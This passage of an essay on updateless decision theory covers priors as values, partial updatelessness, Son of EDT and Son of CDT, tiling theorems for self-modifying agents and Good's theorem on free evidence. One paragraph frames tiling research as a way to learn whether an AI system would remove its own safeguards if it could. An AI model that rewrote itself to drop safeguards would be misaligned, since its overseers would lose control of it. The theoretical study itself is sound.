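We normally criticise a prior by comparing it with what happens. In Dai's urn, the agent that weighted every order of the balls equally gave a second red ball a probability of 4/9 after seeing one red. Suppose another agent puts half its total weight on the order with all five reds first and spreads the rest evenly over the other 251. After one red ball, it gives a second red a probability of 81%. If the balls are well mixed, we would call that agent badly overconfident. On the caring interpretation, it cares as much about one order as about all the others together, and its poor scores in the other orders don't show that it was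 wrong.

Dai's complaint about arbitrariness suggests the reply that a prior has nothing to be accurate about before there is any evidence. That is plausible for the first prior, but not for the walker's 40% chance of rain, which presumably rests on years of weather observations. The interpretation therefore suits some priors better than others, and an important question is how early an updateless agent should fix its prior.

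Treating priors as values would also make it harder to learn from other people. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai observes that if two people share a prior and trust each other, one can tell the other her conclusions instead of sharing all her evidence. He suggests that evolution may have favoured common priors for this reason and left people to differ in their utilities. If people's priors differ because they care about different worlds, a speaker's estimate of "70% likely" reflects her values as well as her evidence.

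### The case for expected utility

The caring interpretation also weakens the usual grounds for maximising expected utility. The standard derivations assume some form of *Independence*, which requires that an agent's preferences about one possible world don't depend on what happens in the others. Dai gives an example in which a coin toss distinguishes two worlds, and an agent can have an apple in both, an orange in both, or one fruit after heads and the other after tails. Suppose it prefers either mixture to having the same fruit in both worlds. By Independence, preferring an apple after heads and an orange after tails to two oranges implies that it prefers an apple in the heads world, but preferring the reverse mixture to two apples implies that it prefers an orange there. These implications contradict each other, so the agent's preferences violate Independence.

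On the ordinary reading of probability, a preference for such mixtures is odd, because the agent will eat only one piece of fruit and nobody enjoys the variety. But if both worlds are real and the agent cares about both, wanting variety across them is no odder than wanting different restaurants in different towns. Yudkowsky had argued that agents who violate Independence can be exploited through a series of trades that leaves them poorer. Dai replies that such a series generally requires circular preferences, and the fruit-lover's preferences needn't be circular. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once also makes no series of choices that an exploiter could set against one another.

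UDT does not require Independence, because the utility function in Dai's general form rates a whole list of histories together. But an agent that violates Independence may have no separate weights on worlds to interpret as caring or belief. A defender who wants to keep the weights could treat Independence as a value in its own right, arguing that an apple is no less good for the person who eats it when someone in another world eats one too. Dai thought human preferences come close to satisfying Independence, but in 2009 he could not explain why.

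## Partial updatelessness and the choice of prior

Someone has to decide which evidence goes into a prior, whether its weights express belief or care. An agent whose acts didn't depend on anything it had learned could hardly cross a road, while an agent that updates on everything refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Many agents fall between these extremes and use only some of what they know when they choose.

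### What an agent can ignore

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, says that an agent *updates on* a fact *p* if some of its acts would have been different had *p* been different. In the card game with Bob, Alice updates on her card if she shows a Low card but would have hidden a High one. She does not update on it if she would hide the card either way.

Now suppose Alice has a second piece of information. She has seen a friend put 40 cents under one of two cups, and she may lift one cup and keep what she finds. The friend was equally likely to choose either cup, and Bob has no interest in them. If Alice uses what she saw, she gets 40 cents, and if she lifts the left cup regardless, she gets 20 cents on average. In the card game, she loses 50 cents on average if she uses her card and 25 cents if she always hides it. The two facts allow four agents, with these average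 results:

```
                  ignores both: −5¢
                 /                 \
  ignores card only: +15¢     ignores cup only: −30¢
                 \                 /
                  ignores neither: −10¢
```

Agents higher up in the diagram ignore more. No line joins the two in the middle, because each ignores a fact that the other uses. Partly updateless theories therefore form a *lattice* rather than a single scale, as Soto notes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), so a single number can't answer the question "how updateless should an agent be?" The two agents in the middle each ignore one fact, but one of them does 45 cents better than the other.

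With three facts, there are eight possible agents, and with *n* facts there are 2ⁿ. An agent could also ignore a fact with some fixed probability, or ignore five facts unless at least three of them are true. One of Soto's readers suggested that agents ignore observations but use the results of their own calculations. An actual agent could learn endlessly many facts, so it can't decide in advance whether to ignore each one. It has to adopt a rule that sorts facts as they come up, often without knowing how the rule will treat most of them. Working that out beforehand might reveal a fact the agent would have preferred to ignore.

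Soto's test concerns acts, so it doesn't quite match the usual meaning of "updateless". A UDT 1.1 agent in Alice's place would choose the policy of hiding every card and lifting the cup with the money. By Soto's test, it updates on the cup, although it never revises the prior it uses to rank policies. Yudkowsky commented on Soto's post that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to judge which facts the later acts should depend on, and that different priors lead to different judgements.

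### How much depends on the prior

The prior hardly matters in what Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls "all-upside" cases, where updateless reasoning leaves the agent better off in its actual situation. In the symmetrical mugging, for example, an agent that always pays gains overall however the coin lands, so paying is the better policy whatever probability the prior gives to heads. Demski calls the standard mugging "mixed-upside". The gain there goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and whether paying is worthwhile depends on the prior.

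At the usual stakes, paying is the better policy whenever the prior gives heads a probability above 1/101. An agent with a fixed prior above that threshold pays in every such game, however the coins behave. If it started out certain that all coins are fair, but the predictor uses a trick coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses, it loses an average of $89.90 a game. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, giving heads a prior probability of 1/200 when the coin is fair, refuses to pay and forgoes an average of $4,950 a game.

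The date at which the agent fixes its prior can prevent either loss or cause it. Suppose that the agent can read a long public record of the predictor's earlier tosses before the game begins. Its average winnings per game are then

| When the agent fixes its prior | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the record | $4,950 | −$89.90 |
| After the record, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
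| After learning how the coin landed | $0 | $0 |

and the middle date is at least as good as the others for both coins. (An agent that began with a less rigid prior could have made its policy depend on the record, as in Dai's urn, though some priors block this kind of learning.) The right date is obvious here because the puzzle separates the useful evidence from the evidence to ignore. Most situations don't come with such a label.

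### When to fix the prior

After a week of discussions with updateless decision theorists, Cole Wyeth found that they disagreed about how early the agent's prior should be. Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) suggests that the strongest and perhaps original view is "as early as possible", even before the agent exists, because somebody may have studied the agent's design when deciding whether to create it. For example, a builder might make the agent only if he predicts that it will hand over half its earnings. Once the agent knows that it exists, it gains nothing by paying, so it has a reason to pay only if it uses a prior from before it knew this. Meacham's preferred prior, the probabilities that a person ought to have without any evidence, goes back equally far.

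Wyeth objects that such an agent would choose its policy knowing nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish, which would greatly magnify any fault in its prior. Someone who believes that all possible worlds are real might answer that an agent choosing from total ignorance would do best across all of them. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse and doubts that a practical agent could form preferences about it. Even if an agent could, Wyeth expects that agents that cared only about our universe would outcompete that agent here.

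A later candidate is the moment of creation. Demski adopts this date in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, which uses "updateless" for an agent that uses some decision theory to choose its policy as soon as it is created. Causal theorists have a particular reason to care about this moment, because a new agent's design can't affect anything that happened earlier. LessWrong writers use "Son of CDT" for the agent that a causal decision theorist would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own program. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the new program. If the predictor instead examined the agent's parent and predicted what it would become, the agent takes both boxes. Two equally accurate predictors may therefore get different responses just because one made its prediction a day earlier. A causal theorist can defend the difference,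 but the agent loses most of $1,000,000 because of it.

Wyeth is more sympathetic to fixing the prior shortly after creation, when the agent knows the basic facts about its universe. The agent can't make all its commitments then, Wyeth argues, because no agent can think through every useful one at once. On this account, updatelessness makes up for the shortage of thinking time by letting the agent work out later what it would have committed itself to at that date, and act accordingly.

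The latest of the four dates is the moment when the agent first understands the issue. Schmied's general commitment works this way, since nobody can make it before understanding what it is for. An agent who chooses this date can use what she has learned as an adult and needn't defer to, say, a religion she was brought up in and has since left. She also relies on probabilities she actually held, whereas the earliest dates require a state of mind nobody has ever had. But if she first hears of the issue from Omega, along with the news that the coin landed tails, she won't pay, because she already knows the result by this date. The date may also be too early in other respects. Soto warns that people who fixed their priors today wouldn't know what they were missing, and that the decision could seriously backfire.

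A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggested looking instead at what the predictor knew when it set up the game. Demski replied with an example in which the predictor asks for $10 and would have paid $1,000,000 in a world that the agent's prior makes incredibly unlikely. If the prior gave that world, say, one chance in ten million, the chance of winning the $1,000,000 would be worth about 10 cents, so it would be a bad bargain to pay $10 for it because the predictor thought that world likely.

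### Learning which prior to use

Someone who designs an agent also has to choose its prior. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes a designer who knows exactly what humans value and how to build an updateless agent, and only has to supply the prior. If the prior is too broad, the agent will sacrifice things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. If it contains too much knowledge, the agent will turn down trades people would have made, just as an agent whose prior includes the result of the toss won't pay. The natural solution is to give the agent the human prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is.

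Suppose the designer has narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and the agent will be able to find out which is correct. In a mugging, one might give heads a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/1,000. An agent that weighted the candidates equally and never revised those weights would put heads at about 25% and pay. If the second candidate is the true human prior, people would regard that as wasting an average of $89.90 a game. In Demski's version, the same kind of mistake leads to a catastrophe, so people would clearly want the agent to update on which candidate is theirs. Demski concludes that people should likewise keep correcting their own prior as they learn more, because they are still working out which one they endorse.

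In reply, Dai questioned the assumption that priors are subjective, and described finding the right one as part of the work of philosophy. Soto raised the more practical difficulty that an agent can't be sure it is safe to update even on "which beliefs I endorse", because somebody might punish it for doing so. Demski was content to assume there is no such punishment when proving results about ideal cases. That assumption is harmless if predictors care only whether the agent pays, but less safe if they study how the agent forms its opinions.

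### Son of EDT

Wyeth's own suggestion avoids choosing a single date. It starts with an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and therefore updates on everything. At each stage, the agent considers which future policy would be best given all it knows. If a commitment looks worthwhile, it binds itself, perhaps by rewriting its program, and it may make further changes as it learns more. The result is "Son of EDT", the agent that an EDT agent would turn itself into.

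Suppose this agent has read the predictor's record and thinks it might be asked to play. It commits to paying if the record suggests a fair coin, but not if the record suggests the trick coin. It therefore gets the results in the middle row of the table without being told when to fix its prior. If Omega's request takes it completely by surprise, it has made no commitment and keeps its $100. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask an agent to do well only on problems it anticipated, and expects Son of EDT to behave about as sensibly as UDT except perhaps around the time of its creation. Meacham would presumably object that an agent that never had the chance to commit still needs advice.

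The proposal also has to specify which commitments the agent may revise. If the agent can reconsider its promise to pay after learning that the coin landed tails, it will break the promise, and an accurate predictor will foresee this. The commitment therefore has to remain binding after the agent learns the result of the toss. But if it remains binding whatever the agent learns, it will still bind the agent after it discovers that the coin was a trick one. To avoid both problems, the agent must specify in advance which evidence would release it, using only what it knows at the time.

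Wyeth calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle" and points out two weaknesses. First, an agent free to rewrite itself might do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and so repeat the mistake Wyeth criticises in UDT. Wyeth responds that letting a new agent modify itself is dangerous under any decision theory, unless somebody can undo the changes and start again. The designer could withhold the ability until the agent knew more, but would then be deciding for the agent when to start. Second, evidential decision theory does not tile, meaning that agents that use it may want to replace it. One change could lead to another until the agent had a policy nobody understood. Wyeth suspects that researchers could still analyse how it would behave on the problems they care about.

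Wyeth defends the proposal by observing that people who debate which decision theory to build into a machine already do something similar, since they use everything they know about our universe to choose a policy for an agent. Wyeth doubts that they can arrive at a better theory of agency than Son of EDT if they reason as Bayesians. This is a good argument for using present knowledge to choose a design, but people who do so might decide to build an updateless agent.

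### Deciding what to ignore

Soto argues that learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use can't work in general. If an agent's decision about which facts to use depends on the facts, the agent has already lost the advantage of ignoring them, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless.

Alice would run into this problem if she looked at her card before deciding whether to use it. She would use a Low card, by showing it, and ignore a High one, by hiding it. Bob would then know from her decision which card she had, and her average loss would be 50 cents again.

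The best reply is that Alice can decide to ignore her card without relying on which card it is. She knows the rules and knows that Bob understands her well, which is enough to conclude that she should hide whatever she draws. She can follow this reasoning even after looking, provided she would have reached the same conclusion with the other card. One of Soto's readers added that an agent can always do what it would have done without the information, so information should never hurt it. Alice also doesn't have to ignore the card for every purpose. If a quiz-show host privately offered her a prize for naming it, she could use it to answer and still ignore it when playing against Bob. Soto describes a similar arrangement, but notes that an agent seldom knows in advance all the situations in which a fact will be useful or harmful.

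Soto accepts that such rules may work well for particular agents, and that agents might find classes of facts that are usually safe to use, but objects to the idea that one rule could work for every prior. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that Bob always says one half when he can't see the card. By her prior, showing Low cards and hiding High ones costs her only 12.5 cents on average, so she adopts that policy and loses 50. Bob's answers would soon reveal her mistake, but she will change her policy only if she has already decided to let her acts depend on them.

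## Whether a self-modifying agent would become updateless

Suppose an agent can rewrite its own program, updates on everything it learns, and expects to meet predictors like Omega. It can foresee that it will refuse to pay after tails and will therefore get nothing after heads, so it would do better to edit its program now so that it pays. Updating thus seems to undermine itself, since an agent that updates has a reason to stop. The argument would be even stronger if the agent would replace updating with UDT, but what it adopts depends on when it can rewrite itself.

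### What an updating agent turns into

Suppose the predictor always forecasts correctly whether the agent will pay, and allows for any rewriting. Unless the agent rewrites itself, it will refuse. By the agent's own reckoning, rewriting itself to pay is then worth

| When the agent can rewrite itself | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines it | $4,950 | $4,950 |
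| The day after the examination, before the toss | −$50 | $4,950 |
| After learning that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

A causal agent declines in the second case because the change comes too late to affect the forecast. Its successor, Son of CDT, is therefore only partly updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* observes that an evidential agent's successor may also pay a predictor who examined the agent before the change, because the decision to go updateless was evidence of what that predictor had forecast.

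Soares and Fallenstein show that the timing of self-modification matters, using a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before the copying will make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only afterwards, it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, the agent expects 2*p* from rewriting itself to cooperate and 2*p* + 1 from leaving itself alone, so it leaves itself alone. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. The agent has the same preferences at both times, but it judges its options by what it can cause from that time on.

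Anyone who holds an old copy of the agent's program can exploit this. In a variant of the virus blackmail, the researcher steals the trading program's original source code, and the program can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If the program would bind itself to refuse his demand, he could work that out from the stolen code and would leave it alone. But a causal agent thinks it can't influence the model of itself that he is studying. If the model binds itself, the agent is safe anyway. If the model doesn't, he will release the virus, and an agent that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent therefore declines to bind itself, and he blackmails it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure the model won't bind itself would pay $49 million to stop somebody else from making the change.

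They conclude that self-modifying causal agents would not converge on a satisfactory way of making decisions, and that evidential agents are unstable for similar reasons. An updating agent that foresees such problems will therefore modify itself into an agent that does not follow UDT.

### A proof for UDT 1.1

An agent that already follows UDT might still have no reason to change. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof of this and offered several as mathematical sketches. A decision procedure *tiles* if an agent that follows it doesn't want to replace it, so it repeats over time like a tile across a floor. In their terms, an earlier self *trusts* a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one, given the chance.

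Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. To trust a successor that works the same way, such an agent needs a guarantee that the successor's proofs are sound. Löb's theorem is an obstacle because it implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

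The formalism of Demski and colleagues treats self-modification as a kind of act that forces certain entries in the agent's policy. Each self-modifying act has a double, which looks the same from outside but changes nothing. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the double is pretending to solder. To find a policy's *effective policy*, we replace each self-modifying act with its double, write in the entries the act would have forced, and repeat until no self-modification is left. The formalism requires that this process always ends in a single result and that every self-modification is certain to work.

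Suppose that on Monday the agent in the mugging can install a device that will make it pay after tails:

| Act on Monday | Entry for tails | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Refuse | Pretend to install, then pay |
| Install | Pay | Pretend to install, then pay |
| Pretend to install | Pay | Pretend to install, then pay |
| Pretend to install | Refuse | Pretend to install, then refuse |

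The *policy fairness* assumption is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The agent's success may depend on what it does, but not on how it comes to do it. For example, a fair problem can penalise agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. A tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind. Otherwise, somebody could offer a million dollars to any agent that rewrote itself, and a sensible agent would rewrite itself to get the money.

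Under policy fairness, the first three policies in the table are each worth $4,950, and the third involves no rewriting. The proof for UDT 1.1 applies the same idea to every policy π. By fairness,

E[*u* | π* = π] = E[*u* | π* = eff(π)],

where π* is the agent's own policy and eff(π) is the effective policy of π. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, the agent can always match a self-modifying policy with one that leaves its program alone. It therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent.

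An updating agent can't use this proof. On Monday it would like to follow the third policy, but when it sees tails it will choose again using its new probabilities and refuse, so it needs the device to get the same result.

The fairness assumption also leaves out some ordinary reasons for an agent to rewrite itself. For example, a change that let the agent reach the same decisions faster would leave its effective policy the same, so under the assumption, the extra speed would have no value.

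### Trusting a later self one cannot predict

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses Monday's act and its response to tails in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self to decide well. They want a theorem that respects the *Vingean Principle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed in 2013. Under this principle, a tiling result should allow for an earlier self that can't predict what the later one will do, and so has to base its trust on how the later one makes decisions. UDT 1.0 fits the principle better because it chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others.

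But an agent using UDT 1.0 would sometimes choose to rewrite itself. In the problem with the red and green buttons, the agent doubted it would press green on the other try, so it valued red at $4 and chose it. If it could press green and also force itself to press green on the other try, it would value that option at $10 and choose it instead.

The first theorem for UDT 1.0 keeps policy fairness and excludes such cases with a *policy coordination* assumption. This requires that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy, taken singly, also looks at least as good as the act the agent would choose. The two-button case violates the assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single green press looks worse than red. The theorem follows because the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy, so each act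 in the effective policy looks at least as good as the one the agent chooses. Since none of those acts is self-modifying, the agent can't strictly prefer to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues are hard on this theorem too. The agent trusts itself only because they have assumed, without justification, that its decisions look good to it. In their next theorem, the agent has to reason about its own decision rule. It considers an act now and an act at some other observation, and the proof uses five assumptions:

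| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further rewrite. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewriting is worth as much as pretending to rewrite, on the supposition that the later self makes the forced choice anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | Supposing only that the later act will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", the agent expects to do at least as well as if it could name that act. |
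| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later act that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which act the rule will pick. |

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.) The proof compares the value of rewriting with the value of the best present act that leaves the program alone:

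```
rewrite now
  =  pretend, and the later self makes the forced choice
         (fine-grained fairness)
  ≤  the best pair of present and later acts
  ≤  the best present act, and whichever later act
     belongs to the best pair   (faith in joint argmax)
  =  the best present act, and whatever later act
     UDT 1.0 picks              (action coordination)
  =  the best present act       (knowledge of procedure)
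```

Here the agent trusts its later self without knowing what that self will choose. However, Demski and colleagues think that faith in joint argmax comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and they know of no computationally feasible way to handle these without contradiction. They expect they can loosen the severe limit on rewriting, but not remove it for an agent that learns. Such an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it will never have observed all the consequences.

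An unsigned and undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice, though a rewrite can still change only one response. The error passes through the chain without growing, so the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than that amount, and with repeated experience the average error shrinks to zero. This result requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices are related or an agent that keeps trying every option, which an agent that decides only once can't do.

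### When a later self has different correlations

Fine-grained fairness may also fail when two people each build an agent to act for them. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob do this, and that each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a machine that never pays or an updateless evidential agent that uses her prior, and she thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind. By her prior, two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same choice, but her own choice of what to deploy is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do.

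An updateless agent working for Alice would pay. It calculates that paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, because its counterpart, if there is one, will probably pay too. Refusing is worth nothing. But Alice chooses at an earlier stage. Deploying an agent that pays will cost her $1 whatever Bob's side does, so she deploys the machine instead.

Finnveden infers that an evidential agent would not turn itself into an updateless evidential agent. It would want its successor to help those whose decisions were correlated with its own when it made the change, and to ignore correlations that only the successor has. The argument assumes that the agent and its counterpart cannot observe or predict each other. If each could see which successor the other had deployed, the agent would do much better with an updateless one.

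The same reasoning applies to an agent that is already updateless. Suppose Alice is one, and that she can rewrite herself today before choosing tomorrow whether to pay. She expects Bob's updateless agent to pay, if it exists. Her options are

leave herself alone and pay: $5 − $1 = $4

leave herself alone and refuse: $0, because her refusal is evidence that Bob's agent refuses too

rewrite herself today to refuse: $5, because rewriting is no evidence about Bob's agent

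so she rewrites herself. Refusing and rewriting herself to refuse lead to the same outward behaviour, but one is worth $0 and the other $5. The case therefore violates both fairness assumptions, and none of the theorems covers it.

Demski replies that every tiling argument depends on assumptions, so we should ask when a theory tiles rather than whether it does. Ruling out this case requires assuming that a decision has the same correlations as an earlier rewrite that would have forced it. Demski grants that this is a big assumption, but thinks we should expect UDT to need assumptions of this kind. Yudkowsky had argued that a fair problem doesn't penalise an agent for its "ritual of cognition", meaning the way it arrives at its behaviour. Demski regards the difference between rewriting oneself early and deciding late as a difference in ritual.

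Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably answer the objection, but would not want to rely on it in practice. If a person programs an AI today to take a certain act, that decision is probably correlated mostly with the decisions of other humans and other evolved species. If the AI instead decides for itself a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power, its decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other superintelligences. This is hard to dismiss as a difference in ritual, because it affects which other agents are likely to act the same way.

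Alice's case is less convincing as an example of what ordinary agents would do. If Bob is in the same position and reasons as she does, they both deploy machines that never pay, and both get nothing. If they had both deployed updateless agents, each would have been $9 better off. People who reason so similarly have reason to think their choices of what to deploy are correlated, and if Alice thought so, she would deploy the agent that pays. The objection is strongest when the earlier self has much less in common with other decision-makers than the later self will have.

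If UDT doesn't tile without the assumption but still chooses a reasonable successor, Demski would count that in its favour, but would prefer a more general theory that tiles under weaker conditions.

### What stability would prove

Demski and colleagues suggest treating tiling as a condition of rationality, much as Meacham tests whether a theory would recommend itself. But an agent can meet this condition and still decide badly. A machine that refuses every offer and never considers changing itself is stable. The updateless agent that is certain all coins are fair is stable too. It keeps losing money to the predictor with the trick coin, and it sees no reason to change because it judges any change by the same mistaken prior.

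Failing the test doesn't prove a theory false either, if Parfit is right that the best theory may recommend believing another one. An updating agent can therefore accept all these theorems, rewrite itself whenever that looks worthwhile, and still think it rational to keep the $100 when it had no chance to rewrite itself first. In *coherent care*, an essay written while planning another tiling theorem, Demski argues against naive updating but doesn't claim that UDT is the perfect decision theory.

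Stability matters more to someone designing an agent. If the agent can rewrite itself and has a reason to, its original decision theory may be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Demski and colleagues study tiling partly to learn whether an AI system would keep its safeguards if it could remove them.

To show that UDT is stable in realistic conditions, someone would have to prove that it tiles for agents that learn and can make lasting changes to themselves. The proof would also have to avoid assuming that early and late decisions have the same correlations, or give a good reason to think they usually do. A realistic case in which an updateless agent with a sensible prior would accept a loss to change its successor would be strong evidence against UDT's stability.

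The existing theorems start from an agent that already follows UDT, so even a complete proof of stability would not show that updating agents would become updateless. That would take a theorem that starts from some other decision theory and shows that successive rewrites lead to UDT. For causal agents this can't be true in general, because an agent that declines to protect itself against the researcher with its stolen code will still decline after every rewrite it chooses to make.

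## When more information makes an agent worse off

An updating agent that can't rewrite its program can protect itself from its later choices in a cruder way, by avoiding the facts that would change them. If it knows that it will refuse to pay once it sees that the coin landed tails, it may want somebody to keep the coin covered. This is odd because, on the standard account of why anyone should gather evidence, a rational agent never expects free information to make its decision worse.

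### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the result behind that account in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should bother to make new observations. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose that an agent can either choose an act now, or first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence *e* is true and then choose. Let P(*e*) be the probability of each piece, and EU(*a* | *e*) the expected utility of act *a* once the agent has learned it. The two courses are worth

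choose now: max_a Σ_e P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

look first: Σ_e P(*e*) × max_a EU(*a* | *e*)

In the first line, the agent picks a single act whatever the evidence, while in the second it picks the best act for each piece of evidence. Each of those acts is at least as good, given its evidence, as the single act, so the second sum can't be smaller. It is larger if some possible evidence would make a different act strictly better.

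Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money $1 bet on a racehorse, Red Rum. Suppose you think Red Rum has a 40% chance of winning, and a tipster offers you a free forecast. He is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. You would put the chance of a win at 70% if he forecasts a win and 10% if he forecasts a loss.

| | He forecasts a win | He forecasts a loss | Average |
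|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | $0.40 | −$0.80 | −$0.20 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Listen, then choose | $0.40 | $0 | $0.20 |

Listening to the tipster is worth 20 cents. Even a tipster who knew nothing about horses would do you no harm if you knew he was ignorant, because you would decline the bet whatever he said.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Looking costs nothing, and doesn't change how good the outcomes are.
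- The state of the world doesn't depend on whether the agent looks or on what it then does.
- Nobody responds to what the agent knows, or to what it would do if it knew.
- The agent will condition on what it learns and then maximise expected utility.

### Spoiled matches and unmarked clocks

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film as an example of a test that uses up what it tests. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would lose interest in the novel if he learned who the villain was, so he has good reason not to read a plot summary before choosing. Pruss (2026) points out that Good's theorem doesn't apply directly to an experiment that makes something happen instead of just revealing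 it. The orthodox view can accommodate these exceptions by counting the burnt match and the spoiled plot as losses.

An agent may also have reason to fear that it will misuse the evidence. Skyrms imagines a captor who is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner is better off without the experiment. Good's proof works only if the agent is certain that it will update properly and then act on the result.

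Even that certainty may not be enough. Ahmed and Salow discuss an unmarked clock, which Ye reduces to four positions in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. From a glance at the single hand, you learn only that it is at its true position or one of the two next to it. You may bet that the position is even or that it is odd, winning 40 cents if you are right and losing 60 cents if you are wrong. Before looking, you think both equally likely, so you decline. Suppose you look and the hand is at 1. Your evidence leaves 4, 1 and 2, so you become two-thirds confident that the position is even, bet on that, and lose. The same thing happens at every position, so a free glance is certain to cost you 60 cents.

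You could avoid the loss if you knew exactly what your evidence was, because only a hand at 1 leaves 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities. But the example assumes your eyesight isn't good enough for that. Good's proof requires the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive, and here they overlap. Some philosophers deny that a person can be mistaken or unsure about what her evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle this, and conclude only that the advice to look before you leap isn't the platitude it seems.

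People whose preferences violate Independence have another reason to avoid evidence. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Ahmed and Salow use one draw from a hundred numbers to determine the outcomes in both choices, and suppose that you can find out before choosing whether the number is among the first eleven. If it is, both choices become one between a sure $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. You will then be willing to take the option you had rejected in one of the original choices, so when facing that choice you would rather not know. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails, on plausible decision theories, for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise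 to express as single probabilities.

### Evidential and causal agents who would rather not look

The exceptions closest to the counterfactual mugging involve predictors. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, the experimenter offers you a look inside the opaque box before you choose, and tells you that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential theorist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice will no longer be evidence about the contents. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects to get $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she takes one box without looking, so she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed.

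David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish the charge, since cohesive and functional decision theory also recommend taking one box. Unlike the ostrich, an updateless agent can look inside the opaque box without ending up worse off, because it can still take only that box after seeing the million.

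A causal theorist can look too, because she takes both boxes either way. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory as long as the information is free and only informs the agent about the state of the world. But the act of looking may be evidence about the state, apart from anything the agent sees. Schwarz gives an example in which you must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The other box is empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

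If you don't look, you will take the white box, which by your present probabilities is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If you look, you will become confident that the predictor expected you to look, and you will take the black box, which by the same present probabilities is worth only 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. Looking can't change what is in the boxes, so a causal theorist sees its only effect as making her choose the worse one. She would pay up to 50 cents to keep the curtains closed, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money.

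Maher's *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory* (1990) had already shown that causal theorists may refuse free observations in this way. Maher also proved that they never do so if they can control their future choices. In Schwarz's case, a causal theorist who could look outside and still take the white box would expect $1 either way. So she chooses not to look in order to avoid her own later choice, which she can't control.

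Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, proposes a smaller change to causal theory. An agent should never choose an option that would look worse than an alternative once she supposes that she will choose it. Under a set of plausible assumptions, gathering free evidence always passes this test. Looking out of the window passes too, because if she supposes that she will look, the black box probably holds $1 and the white box is probably empty. But staying away from the window also passes, so the rule permits looking without requiring it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz acknowledges that in some problems every option fails the test, so the rule permits none of them.

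### Keeping the coin covered

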